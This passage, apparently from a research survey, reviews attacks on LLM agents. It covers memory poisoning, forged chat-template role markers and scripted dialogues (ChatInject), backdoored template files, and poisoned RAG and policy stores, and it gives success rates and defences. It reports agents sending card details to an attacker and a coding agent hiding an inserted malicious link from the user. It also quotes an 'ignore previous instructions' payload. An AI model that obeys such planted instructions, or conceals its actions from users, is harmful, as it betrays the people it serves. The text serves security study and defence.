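| Memora | 97.85%, 98.92% | 86.18%, 92.81% | 23.65%, 32.07% | 20.38%, 29.76% | 38.71%, 66.67% |

With the ordinary payload, Letta brought the poison back in 64.88% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.59% of those. Multiplying the two gives Letta's reach per task:

$$0.6488 \times 0.2359 \approx 0.153$$

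This product doesn't need to include the write rate, because the retrieval rate is already calculated over every later task, including those in runs where the poison never got into memory.

Letta's reach per trajectory, 16.67%, is barely higher than its reach per task, so in the few runs where the attack worked, it must have worked on most of the later tasks. That fits Letta's design, because the agent sees a poisoned core block on every task. Graphiti had the opposite pattern, with half of Letta's reach per task but a higher reach per trajectory. An attacker who needs only one payment might prefer a victim that uses Graphiti, while one who wants a copy of every invoice would do better against Letta.

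Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the ordinary payload. The researchers suspect that its model drops some details when extracting facts. A language model judged whether the payload had been stored, and it counted even a fragment of the payload's meaning as a success. The same rule applied to retrieval, so some of the low use rates may come from fragments that no longer contained instructions for the agent.

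The use rates are also much lower than the 60% to 89% that Pulipaka and colleagues measured for actions. The later tasks in *MemoryDojo* are the next ones in the sequence, and many give the agent no particular reason to send money or an email. Rates are higher when a test uses only tasks to which the planted rule applies. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that an agent had stored an attacker's rule, such as naming a different firm as the recipient of expense payments, and then gave it one relevant task in a new session. Across four combinations of agent and model, the agents followed rules from outside content in 59.38% to 76.39% of cases.

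### Why Graphiti seldom recalls what it stores

Graphiti stored the ordinary payload in 98.39% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In the setup Yang and colleagues tested, a search returns only the extracted facts about relationships between people and things, not the episodes. An instruction to transfer money on every future task doesn't naturally describe a relationship between two entities, so Graphiti may never extract it as a fact. In one banking run they inspected, the episode contained the payload word for word, but none of the facts returned to the agent mentioned it.

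This arrangement isn't peculiar to their experiment. *ColaBench* (2026), a test of how personal agents find information, sets Graphiti up in the same way.

Memora goes back to the original text much more readily. In one example, its search returned twelve facts, none through a direct match with the poisoned session. But one harmless fact was linked to that session, so Memora added the whole episode to the agent's context window. Following links helps an agent recover details that a short fact leaves out, but it can also recover a payload.

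The agent completed about 80% of tasks with Graphiti, more than with any other system, so Graphiti's low reach didn't make the agent worse at its work. But AgentDojo's tasks were originally independent requests, so they barely test whether an agent's memory is useful. The payload also remains in Graphiti's store, and a developer who changed the search to return episodes as well as facts would probably expose the agent to it.

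### Tuning the payload to the memory system

Yang and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write and revise the payloads. They gave it the attacker's goal, a description of the memory system and a general account of the domain. It tried each version on practice tasks with different tools from those in the benchmark. After each round, it received feedback on how often the attack had worked and at what stage it had failed. The researchers then chose the version with the highest reach per task among those that still let the agent complete enough of its legitimate work.

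Reach rose for all five systems, though only slightly for Graphiti, because tuning did not help the payload get through its search. Mem0 stored the tuned payload more often. Letta retrieved it only slightly more often, but its use rate rose from 23.59% to 64.06%, which tripled its reach per task.

The tuned payloads were often weaker in the session where the agent first read them. The immediate attack success rate fell from 23.12% to 4.30% with Graphiti and from 20.97% to 9.68% with Mem0. A company that tested its agent one session at a time would conclude that these payloads were less dangerous, although they did more damage later.

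Tuning also increased propagation. Among sessions where any poisoned record reappeared, a newer one was present in 18% to 40% with the ordinary payload and 37% to 63% with the tuned payload, depending on the system. In those sessions, deleting only the original record would have left another copy in the agent's context window. The researchers suggest that several copies can make the instruction look like an established requirement. That's plausible, but the causation may also run the other way, since an agent that follows the instruction more often will create more records of doing so.

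A user might notice some of these attacks. With the tuned payload, the agent's task completion rate dropped from 69.46% to 53.67% on Letta and from 72.25% to 60.74% on A-MEM. But an attack needn't interfere with the user's task. In 55.71% of the *MemHarmBench* cases where a rule had been stored, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the task and showed no odd behaviour.

The researchers also ran the tuned payloads on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Graphiti had the lowest reach per task with every model, while A-MEM and Memora had consistently high reach. Results still varied greatly by model. With GLM, Letta retrieved the poison in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.09% of them.

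### Tasks in other domains

In the 31 mixed trajectories, an agent might read the banking payload and then spend several sessions on travel and office work before its next payment. The attack was much less effective outside the payload's domain. On Letta, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 38.06% of later tasks in that domain and 6.37% of later tasks in other domains. On Graphiti, the rates were 10.94% and zero.

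In other domains, the memory system retrieved the poisoned content less often, and the agent was much less likely to act on it when it did. A-MEM retrieved it in 81.97% of tasks within the domain and 66.00% outside. After retrieval, the agent acted on it 27.26% of the time within the domain and 5.37% outside. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar pattern with unrelated requests.

### What fifty earlier sessions change

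Sunil and colleagues showed that six legitimate records could nearly stop MINJA, but they tested only one pair of patients. Yang and colleagues loaded each memory system with 38 to 62 recorded conversations, about 500 messages in all, before the first task. In one, a user who had enjoyed some nature and crime documentaries asked for more.

Each cell of the table gives two figures for the mixed trajectories, the first with an empty memory and the second with this history.

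| System | Retrieval rate | Reach per task | Reach per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99%, 37.98% | 8.24%, 4.66% | 46.77%, 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13.17%, 5.32% | 2.73%, 1.54% | 25.00%, 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66%, 7.94% | 14.29%, 0% | 37.90%, 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02%, 19.38% | 6.43%, 2.58% | 32.26%, 21.77% |
| Memora | 74.42%, 44.18% | 8.44%, 5.32% | 60.48%, 45.16% |

The history barely affected whether the systems stored the payload. Letta, for example, still stored it in 95.97% of runs. But with more records to choose from, every system retrieved it less often. On A-MEM and Memora, the agent was about as likely as before to act on the payload once it was retrieved, so nearly all of the protection came from other records competing with the payload in the search.

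Letta went from the highest reach per task to none. The researchers think that Letta's existing memories influenced what it moved into the core blocks and how it summarised new material, so the poison usually wasn't stored permanently. Letta's reach per task also dropped in a separate test on the single-domain trajectories, from 46.26% when the tuned payload arrived in the first session to 6.65% when it arrived halfway through. Most of those trajectories have ten sessions or fewer, so a handful of earlier tasks was apparently enough to cause the drop. Mem0's reach rose slightly in the same test, from 21.02% to 25.00%.

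Letta's result of zero doesn't prove that an established user is safe. Yang and colleagues tuned their payloads only on agents that started with empty memories. An attacker could first fill a practice copy of Letta with harmless records, as the attacker in PipePoison does, and then look for wording that still gets into a core block.

The history may also understate the protection in other systems, because its general conversations compete less directly with a false payment instruction than an accountant's real payment records would.

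After the last task, the researchers asked a question about the earlier conversations. Reading the payload had the side effect of making agents with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 answer less accurately, while agents with Letta and Memora showed no significant change.

### Whether a poison lasts indefinitely

It is safer to claim that poison stays in memory indefinitely than that it keeps affecting the agent's behaviour. With a full memory, Letta stored the poison in nearly every run, but the agent never acted on it. In the mixed trajectories that began with an empty memory, reach per task fell as the poison got older on every system except Letta, where it stayed at around 15% even when more than 30 sessions had passed since the attack. This is the experiment's best support for a lasting effect, but only six of the 31 task sequences are long enough to include sessions that late, and the longest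 has 60 sessions. The tasks also ran one after another, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens over months of real time.

A low rate per task can still be serious, because a single success, such as a fraudulent transfer, can harm the user even if the agent handles later tasks correctly. With a full memory, Memora's reach was 5.32% of tasks but 45.16% of trajectories. The researchers ran each of the 31 sequences with four attacker goals, for a total of 124 runs with about 21 later tasks each on average. The attack therefore worked at least once in 56 runs, and an average of two or three times in each of those.

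### How far the ranking of systems holds

*ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared A-MEM and Mem0 and found the opposite order. The researchers added false records that closely resembled genuine ones, asked questions about long conversations, and scored the agent's answers by their overlap with the correct ones. With a small Llama model, false records saying there was no information on a subject lowered the score by 72.9% on Mem0 but only 13.9% on A-MEM.

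Whether A-MEM or Mem0 is safer for a company depends on which attack the company is worried about. Piehl and colleagues tested whether false records made an agent lose track of the truth, while Yang and colleagues tested whether it carried out a planted instruction. A-MEM keeps much of each session's text, which may preserve true details and hostile instructions equally well. When Piehl and colleagues planted a false answer to a specific question instead, A-MEM and Mem0 did about equally badly, with falls of 40.2% and 44.1%.

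The settings also affect the ranking. In *MemoryDojo*, Mem0 could return 20 facts and A-MEM only five notes, so the experiment compares the products as configured and doesn't isolate the effect of storing notes rather than facts. All the tests with mixed domains or a full memory used GPT-5.6 Luna, which also judged whether a stored or retrieved record contained the poison. A consistent mistake in its judgments would distort the write, retrieval and use rates together.

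Yang and colleagues did not test any memory defences and planted only one payload in each run. They had not released their code when they published the paper, so other researchers could not yet rerun the comparison or add a defence to it.

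## Template injection: forged role markers and altered template files

"Template injection" refers to three attacks that need different defences. An attacker can imitate a chat template's role markers in an email or web page. An attacker can also get ordinary text into a slot in an application's prompt template, where it has the same authority as the surrounding message. Finally, an attacker can alter the template file that comes with a model before anyone installs the model.

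The supplier's invoice shows how forged markers differ from a badly placed slot. The words in capitals stand for role markers.

| Role the software assigned | Clean prompt | Forged markers in the email | Supplier's entry in a system slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | SYSTEM, company rules | SYSTEM, company rules | SYSTEM, company rules, supplier's entry with a planted instruction |
| User | USER, request to pay the invoice | USER, request to pay the invoice | USER, request to pay the invoice |
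| Tool | TOOL, email with invoice | TOOL, email with invoice, END, SYSTEM, planted instruction | TOOL, email with invoice |

With forged markers, the software records a single tool message, but in the string the model receives, the tool result seems to end early and a new system message seems to follow. In the system slot case, the attacker forges nothing, because the developer's template copied the supplier's entry, including the planted instruction, from the shared folder into the system text, perhaps to keep the bank details at hand.

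An altered template file wouldn't show up in any of these messages, because it adds the attacker's instruction while turning them into a string.

### Outside text in a privileged slot

A model can't be expected to catch an injected instruction in a system slot, because the role markers around it are genuine and the instruction hierarchy gives system text priority. The session summaries on Amazon's platform and the persistent memory in HERMES were both in system slots.

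How often an injected instruction works depends partly on the rank of the message that contains it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, placed the same hidden instruction in either the system message or the user message of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The instruction worked more often in the higher-ranked system message on all five of their datasets.

Developers can avoid the worst of this by keeping text from outside sources in tool messages. Many templates instead insert a document into a user message and mark its start and end with tags or punctuation. An attacker who guesses these delimiters can close the document early, as Unit 42's payload did with the tags around a conversation. The software can prevent this by escaping the inserted text, which means rewriting any delimiters in it so that they are treated as ordinary text. Escaping keeps the document inside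 its tags, but the model may still obey an instruction in it.

### How ChatInject borrows another role's rank

Models learn during training to rely on chat template markers to tell system text from tool output, which makes these markers harder to protect than an application's own tags. If a tool result contains a convincing system marker, the model may treat the text after it as system text.

Before ChatInject (Chang et al., September 2025), attackers used template markers mainly for jailbreaks. ChatBug, an earlier attack discussed in the paper, weakened a model's safety training just by replacing its special tokens. ChatInject uses the markers for indirect prompt injection instead.

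They started with an ordinary payload, made up of the attacker's command and a sentence telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. They then wrapped the sentence in system markers and the command in user markers without changing the wording, so any difference in success came from the markers. In a further version, they replaced the command with a forged conversation.

The table gives attack success rates for six open models whose templates are public. InjecAgent tests whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after one poisoned tool result, while AgentDojo runs a longer task. The AgentDojo average for forged dialogue is calculated from the six rates above it.

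| Model | InjecAgent, plain command | InjecAgent, forged markers | InjecAgent, forged dialogue | AgentDojo, plain command | AgentDojo, forged markers | AgentDojo, forged dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 65.9% | 17.5% | 54.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 14.2% | 16.9% | 0.3% | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 88.3% | 1.0% | 17.2% | 11.1% |
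| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 71.5% | 0.3% | 20.3% | 48.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 61.0% | 5.9% | 29.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 10.4% | 6.1% | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| Average | 15.13% | 45.90% | 52.33% | 5.18% | 32.05% | 38.97% |

Forged markers helped the attacker on every model, but success rates varied widely around the averages. GPT-OSS looks fairly safe on InjecAgent but very vulnerable on AgentDojo, while Llama 4 shows the opposite pattern. Llama 4 completed only 22.8% of the AgentDojo tasks when nobody was attacking it, so its low attack success rates there may be partly due to its failing at the attacker's task as well.

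Forged role markers made attacks on Grok-2 barely more successful on InjecAgent. Its template puts only a light separator between roles, and Chang and colleagues suspect that imitating it therefore gives injected text little authority. They found larger gains in attack success on models with short, explicit markers, such as Qwen3 and GLM-4.5.

Some templates also have markers for the model's private reasoning and tool calls, which an attacker can forge as well. Adding a forged reasoning block in which the model seemed to agree raised the attack's success rate against Qwen3 on AgentDojo from 54.8% to 66.1%. A forged tool call raised it to 69.4%. Both additions slightly lowered the success rate against GPT-OSS.

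The forged markers often interfered with the user's own task. Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of user tasks under the plain attack but 35.0% with forged markers, so its user would have had a fair chance of noticing a problem. GLM-4.5's completion rate fell only from 78.4% to 67.9%.

### A whole conversation in one tool result

An attacker who sends an assistant a single email can't answer its objections, but he can use forged role markers to write an exchange in advance, including both the assistant's objections and the replies to them.

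Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn conversation for each of the attacker's commands. An opening system message presents the command as an extra request the user has authorised. The forged conversation then gives a reason for the action, splits it into steps that look harmless, and ends with the assistant agreeing, so the real model seems to have already accepted the plan when it produces its next output. In their example, the user asks what a transaction requires, and the assistant explains that it needs the phone's model for a compatibility check. The user then asks the assistant to send the transaction with that detail included.

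On InjecAgent, the persuasive conversations worked only with the forged markers. With plain role names instead, they succeeded about 8% of the time on average, less often than a blunt command. On AgentDojo, persuasion had some effect without the markers. The conversations with plain role names succeeded about 20% of the time on average and 60.9% of the time against Qwen3, more often than forged markers without a conversation did against the same model.

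Longer conversations didn't raise the success rate, but they reduced how much of the user's work got done. Time pressure and threats of social punishment generally worked better than negotiation. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 adapt conversations that people had written for real jailbreak attempts. These succeeded 76.3% of the time against Qwen3 and 27.5% against GLM-4.5, compared with 80.5% and 48.1% for the invented ones. Because a model adapted the conversations, this is only a partial test of how well human attackers would do.

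Unlike a real conversation with an attacker, the forged one arrives all at once, so a single-turn filter does receive the whole of it.

### Models with secret templates

Vendors of closed models don't usually publish their templates, so Chang and colleagues tried the templates of seven open model families on GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On InjecAgent, payloads in Qwen3's template succeeded 29.6% of the time on average, compared with 4.4% for plain commands. On AgentDojo the rates were 23.5% and 7.6%.

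An open model's template often worked well against a closed model from the same company. On AgentDojo, the GPT-OSS template raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and the Grok-2 template raised the rate against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. The researchers infer that many closed templates resemble the open ones, which would explain the pattern, but they could not check this.

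The wrong template could make an attack less effective. Grok-2's template reduced attack success against GPT-4o on InjecAgent from 9.6% to 0.7%. Against Gemini on AgentDojo, five of the seven templates did worse than a plain command, and the best raised the success rate only from 8.2% to 10.3%. The abstract's claim that these payloads remain effective against closed models is therefore overstated for Gemini in longer tasks.

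An attacker who doesn't know which model they are targeting can combine role markers from several templates. Chang and colleagues mixed six templates in a random order, and the mixture worked better than a plain command on all three models they tested. It also gave more consistent results than guessing a single template.

All three companies have since released newer models, but there is little evidence on those. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, gives an example of a forged user message working on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, but reports that the technique fails on Claude Haiku 4.5.

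### Where a forged marker gets its authority

Chang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when a model produces the next one. Using conversations from InjecAgent, they measured how the last input token divided its attention between the user's instruction and the attacker's. Adding markers raised the attacker's share from 47.38% to 54.46% on Qwen3 and from 48.59% to 67.90% on GPT-OSS.

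The direction of the shift is consistent with how the attack works, but the larger shift did not come with a higher success rate. GPT-OSS had by far the larger shift, yet ChatInject succeeded against it only 14.2% of the time on InjecAgent, compared with 39.4% for Qwen3. Paying more attention to an instruction evidently doesn't always make a model more likely to follow it, but two models are too few to conclude anything further.

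*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a better way to isolate the cause. A marker in a chat template is normally a reserved token, a single entry in the model's vocabulary with its own learned vector (a list of numbers). In the training data, this token appears wherever a genuine message begins or ends. But the server's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also encode the same characters as ordinary pieces of words. For example, one of Qwen3's twelve-character markers can become either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. The text and anything the company logs are identical in both cases. The tokenizer determines which encoding is used, and the attacker does not control it.

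The researchers forged a block that closed the tool result, opened a system message with the attacker's instruction and then started a user message. They tested each model on two versions of the block, one with the role markers as reserved tokens and one with the markers split into ordinary tokens. Splitting the markers makes the prompt longer, so they split harmless words elsewhere in the reserved version to add the same number of tokens. The table gives success rates on 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wanted a harmful action.

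| Model | Role names in plain words | Forged markers as ordinary tokens | Forged markers as reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% |

On three of the four models, the attack succeeded mostly because of the reserved tokens, which raised its success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points across both InjecAgent attack types. Without these tokens, forged markers worked less well on Llama and Seed-OSS than role names in plain words.

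Qwen3-8B relied mainly on the text of the markers. Capitalizing only the first letter of each marker cut the success rate of the ordinary-token version by 39 percentage points. The model seems to have inferred from the text that a new message had begun, because turning off its written reasoning cut the rate with ordinary tokens from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with reserved tokens rose slightly.

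These results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, who found that a model's internal representation of roles depended on a passage's style and hardly at all on its markers. The two teams used different models, and Ye and colleagues measured an internal state rather than an agent's tool calls. Both findings may be right, since Qwen3-8B can infer roles from text while Llama relies heavily on the reserved token.

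Deng and colleagues had earlier split the markers on Qwen3-8B and found no effect. They measured the probability that the model would make the attacker's call in cases where that call was already almost certain. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that result, then showed that the same split lowered the rate of completed attacks by 54 points.

The token's authority appears to come from instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests in a conversation. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after this stage. None of the untuned versions preferred the reserved markers, and tuning shifted all three towards them. The training that teaches a model to recognise where real messages begin also makes it more likely to accept forged markers.

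The effect was smaller in longer tasks. On 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, reserved tokens added 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. All of these models came out before 2026, so the experiment explains how ChatInject works but doesn't show how well it still works on the newest models.

### Detectors, warnings and stripped markers

Chang and colleagues tested five defences on Qwen3 and Grok-3. Three of them changed the prompt by warning the model about injected instructions, putting delimiters around tool output, or repeating the user's request after that output. These three may have had some effect, but with any of them in place, ChatInject still succeeded more often than a plain injected command did against an undefended agent.

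The other two defences were detectors, an open classifier from Protect AI and a commercial product called Lakera Guard. Both made every attack succeed less often. But when they flagged anything in a tool result, the software removed the whole result, so the agent often couldn't finish its work. The Protect AI detector also flagged so much harmless text that the agent frequently produced blank answers.

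Both detectors missed more forged conversations when the markers were absent, so they seem to react to the markers more than to the persuasion. Including markers makes the model more likely to follow the attacker's text, but it also makes the text easier for a filter to spot.

A more direct defence is format stripping, in which the software deletes role markers from outside text. Chang and colleagues evaded it by randomly removing, replacing or inserting characters in a tenth of the template. A filter looking for exact markers would miss the altered ones, yet the payloads still outperformed plain attacks on all three models they tested.

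Altering a forged role marker too much makes the attack far less successful. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the marker's letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, the success rate on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5% against Qwen3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% against GPT-OSS, the same as for plain commands. They point out that lookalike letters change both the text and the tokens, so this test can't show which of the two the model needed.

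### Escaping special tokens

Deleting role markers from outside text damages harmless documents, such as a manual about chat templates. The tokenizer can instead encode every marker in that text as ordinary tokens, so the text stays readable but contains no reserved tokens. Hugging Face's tokenizer software offers this as an option. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has a setting to reject text that contains such markers.

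Software for running open models doesn't necessarily use these protections. Zhan and colleagues put six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for serving models, and all six reached the model as reserved tokens. A company that runs an open model this way should check its own setup. Customers of a hosted service can't, because they send text and never see how the service encodes it.

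Hugging Face's option is also incomplete because it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares special. Many files don't declare the markers around tool calls and tool results, even though agents receive most outside text between those markers. Among the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, 255 had at least one tool marker that the option left intact.

Zhan and colleagues built a forged block from these tool markers alone. It was 18 to 51 points weaker than a forged system message, depending on the model, but the reserved tokens still added 9.4 to 19.9 points to its success. The option would not have blocked those tokens.

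Their own remedy encodes trusted and untrusted text separately, using a copy of the tokenizer that can't produce reserved tokens for the untrusted text. The model needs no retraining. On 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, the method changed no tokens, and agents completed about as many user tasks as before.

They then searched for ways around it, trying 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers on each model.

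| Model | No defence | Defence, six fixed respellings | Defence, best spelling found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

An adaptive attacker regained most of the success that the defence had removed. On every model except Qwen3-8B, the most successful spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector lies close to the reserved one. In another experiment, the researchers kept Llama's prompt the same but swapped the vector at each marker for that of its nearest ordinary neighbour, and the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time, as often as before. Ordinary tokens work because Llama responds to any vector close enough to the marker's, and no tokenizer setting can remove every ordinary token that comes close.

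Escaping is still worth doing because it takes little effort and defeats a payload copied from a public template on most of these models. But an attacker with a copy of the model and some patience can find a good substitute without access to the victim's server, so a company that runs a well-known open model shouldn't rely on escaping to stop every attack.

### Hidden instructions in a template file

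Escaping doesn't help when the attacker controls the template itself. An open model is distributed as a package of weights, a tokenizer and a chat template. The template is usually a small program written in Jinja, a language for assembling text, and it runs every time someone calls the model. Anyone who edits it can add words to the system message without changing the weights. Planting a hidden behaviour (a backdoor) this way takes far less work than the usual method, which is to retrain the model on poisoned examples.

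In BadTemplate, published in February 2026, the altered template adds an instruction to give any text that contains a trigger a label the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, text-message spam, news topics, encyclopedia entries and product reviews. The trigger was either a meaningless two-letter word or an ordinary sentence about having watched a film.

With the two-letter trigger, Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's label to 99.62% of film reviews and all of the text messages, but only 35.58% of product reviews. Some of the test texts already deserved that label, so a model that classified every text correctly would still give it to 50% of film reviews, which have two labels, and 16.67% of product reviews, which have six. Against this baseline, the attack failed completely on some smaller models, such as Phi-3.5, which gave the attacker's label to 47.00% of film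 reviews.

Accuracy on texts without the trigger mostly stayed close to normal, so a developer running ordinary tests would notice little wrong. One exception was Mistral Small, whose accuracy on spam fell from 77.25% to 51.75%.

The researchers also report success rates of 91% to 100% on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They couldn't alter the templates of these hosted models, so they typed the hidden instruction into the system prompt themselves. This shows that capable models obey such an instruction reliably, but not that an outsider could insert one.

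All of these tests concern classification rather than agents, but a spam filter that passes any message containing a secret word would still be useful to a criminal.

### Altered templates in agents

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied a stealthier version. In BadTemplate, the hidden instruction is in every prompt and the model has to notice the trigger. In their version, the template checks for the trigger and adds the instruction only when it finds one. They write this as

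$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \operatorname{prepend}(\pi,\, T(m)) & \text{if } \tau \text{ occurs in } m_u \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the list of messages and $m_u$ is the latest user message. $T$ is the original template, $T'$ the altered one, $\tau$ the trigger phrase and $\pi$ the hidden instruction. When the trigger is present, the altered template puts the hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise both templates produce the same string, so a developer who inspected those prompts would find nothing. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a file that may have hundreds.

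In tests on 18 open models, the trigger asked for a precise answer, and a hidden instruction told the model to give a plausible but wrong one. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Neither the trigger nor the altered template had much effect without the other.

On AgentDojo, the altered template made agents carry out the attacker's task in 68.9% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral 8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. The researchers call Qwen's low figure an artefact because the model often hit its length limit while reasoning, or reasoned only about the user's task. But a model that reasons only about the user's task has still resisted the attack.

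They also tested two complete agents. In one test, a web-browsing agent shopped at a mock store, and the trigger was the appearance of the card-number and security-code fields at checkout. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. In the other test, the user asked the coding agent OpenHands to make an application ready for production. OpenHands did so, but it also inserted a link to the attacker's script and didn't mention the link in its explanation.

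Defences against indirect injection did little here, since they guard against text in tool results and this instruction arrives as system text. Marking tool output as untrusted made no measurable difference on AgentDojo. On Agent Security Bench, another test of agents, a defensive instruction cut the attack's success rate against Mistral from 83.0% to 36.2%, so the abstract's claim that the attack got past every defence tested isn't quite true. But that defence also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

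### Who has to be deceived

The attacker has to get a developer to install the attacker's copy of a model. Users of a hosted service aren't exposed in this way, because the provider supplies the template. People who use the developer's application can't protect themselves, because they never see the template file.

Developers often download models from people other than the original makers. A maker typically releases the full-size version, and volunteers compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Most of these copies are in a format called GGUF, which stores the weights and the template in one file. According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Developers tend to treat a high download count as a sign that a file is safe.

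Both teams made their own altered files and installed them in the role of the developer. Their success rates therefore apply only once a developer has installed an altered file, and don't measure how many developers would be deceived into installing one.

Both teams report that Hugging Face's automatic scans raised no warning about the files. The scans check uploads for malware and unsafe code, but a template of this kind contains only ordinary program logic and English sentences. For the same reason, the fix for a 2024 flaw that had let templates run arbitrary code on the user's computer doesn't help.

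Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o five times for each of 40 altered templates whether the template contained malicious instructions. It answered yes in 15 of the 200 attempts. The detection rate may be low because an instruction to label a sentence as positive doesn't look harmful by itself. An instruction to send card details to an unknown server would probably be easier to recognise.

A developer can check for tampering more reliably by extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one the model's maker published. An attacker can disguise a trigger to fool a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns, but the extra lines would still show up in the comparison. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for making this comparison.

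The check needs a trustworthy original, and it flags legitimate changes as well as malicious ones. Many organisations edit templates to add their own system prompts or safety rules, and Fogel and colleagues think the false alarms would make the method impractical at scale. False alarms are a serious problem for a platform with thousands of different templates, but much less so for a single company, where somebody can read the differences once, approve the file and check afterwards that it hasn't changed.

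## Planted documents in the sources an agent relies on

To alter a model's template, an attacker has to get a developer to install a file. It is often easier to write to a source the agent consults, such as the shared folder with the supplier's bank details. Anyone can publish a web page, and many employees can upload files to their company's document store. For the attack to work, the agent then has to find the attacker's document among the others and rely on what it contains.

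### How a document reaches the prompt

Software usually draws on such a source through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software splits the documents into passages in advance and indexes them for similarity search, which many agents also use to recall memories. When a question comes in, it pastes the $k$ most similar passages into the prompt, and the model answers from them. A passage's rank in the search doesn't depend on who wrote it or whether it is true.

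In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The retrieval condition requires the passage to be among the $k$ closest passages. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's answer when it has the passage as context.

A planted passage has to be retrieved and has to lead the model to the attacker's answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would match the question almost perfectly, but it contains no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each passage from two parts. GPT-4 writes a false account of about 30 words and tries again if a model that reads only this account doesn't give the attacker's answer, which took between one and three attempts on average. The attacker then puts the question in front of the account. The attacker never reads the source or queries the victim's model,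 and doesn't need to know what retrieval software the victim uses.

In the main test, the researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The software retrieved five passages per question for the model, Google's PaLM 2. The researchers also tried planting other kinds of text.

| Planted text | Planted share of retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
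|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false account alone | 48% | 69% |
| A command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false account | 96% | 97% |

The full attack succeeded 99% and 91% of the time on two larger collections.

The attacker's five passages were among millions, but they only had to rank above the few genuine passages closest to the question he was targeting. The software retrieved five passages, the same number he had planted, so the model rarely had anything genuine to weigh against the false account. The 97% success rate is therefore weak evidence of what a model does when its sources disagree. The test in which the planted passages contained only the false account is slightly better evidence, because on average more than half the retrieved passages were genuine and the attack still succeeded 69% of the time.

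Later work dealt more directly with disagreement between sources. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the planted text mentions the correct answer and dismisses it as outdated. The first version worked only for the question it was written for, so the researchers had a language model write a broader false account. As a defense, *RevPRAG* (2024) checks the model's internal activations for signs of a poisoned answer. PoisonedRAG's success rates were measured on models that are now several generations old, but researchers still use its two conditions.

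### A false policy in a shared store

The attacker in PoisonedRAG wants a wrong answer to one question. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who plants a rule that a company's agents then follow session after session.

The test system has three agents that write a business report together. One gathers data, another analyses the company's obligations, and the last writes the report. All three search the same store of 90 genuine documents, and each receives the three closest matches. The attacker uploads a document in the ordinary way. It reads like a compliance policy and gives regulatory reasons for including an identifier, such as a customer or patient number, that the real rules prohibit in these reports.

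The store doesn't record who uploaded a file, so the fake policy has the same standing as the real ones. The software also saves the agents' outputs to the store after each session. If an agent has summarised the fake policy, agents later retrieve that summary as the company's own work. Deleting the upload may then leave the rule in place, much as poison spread between records in *MemoryDojo*.

Ahad and colleagues tested 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Some cited a regulation and named the identifier, while the most abstract never named it. For each document, they compared the share of the three agents that disclosed the identifier with and without the document in the store. On their main model, GPT-OSS-20B, adding the document raised that share by an average of 69 percentage points. On four other models, the increase was 51 to 64 points.

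### What the headline results leave out

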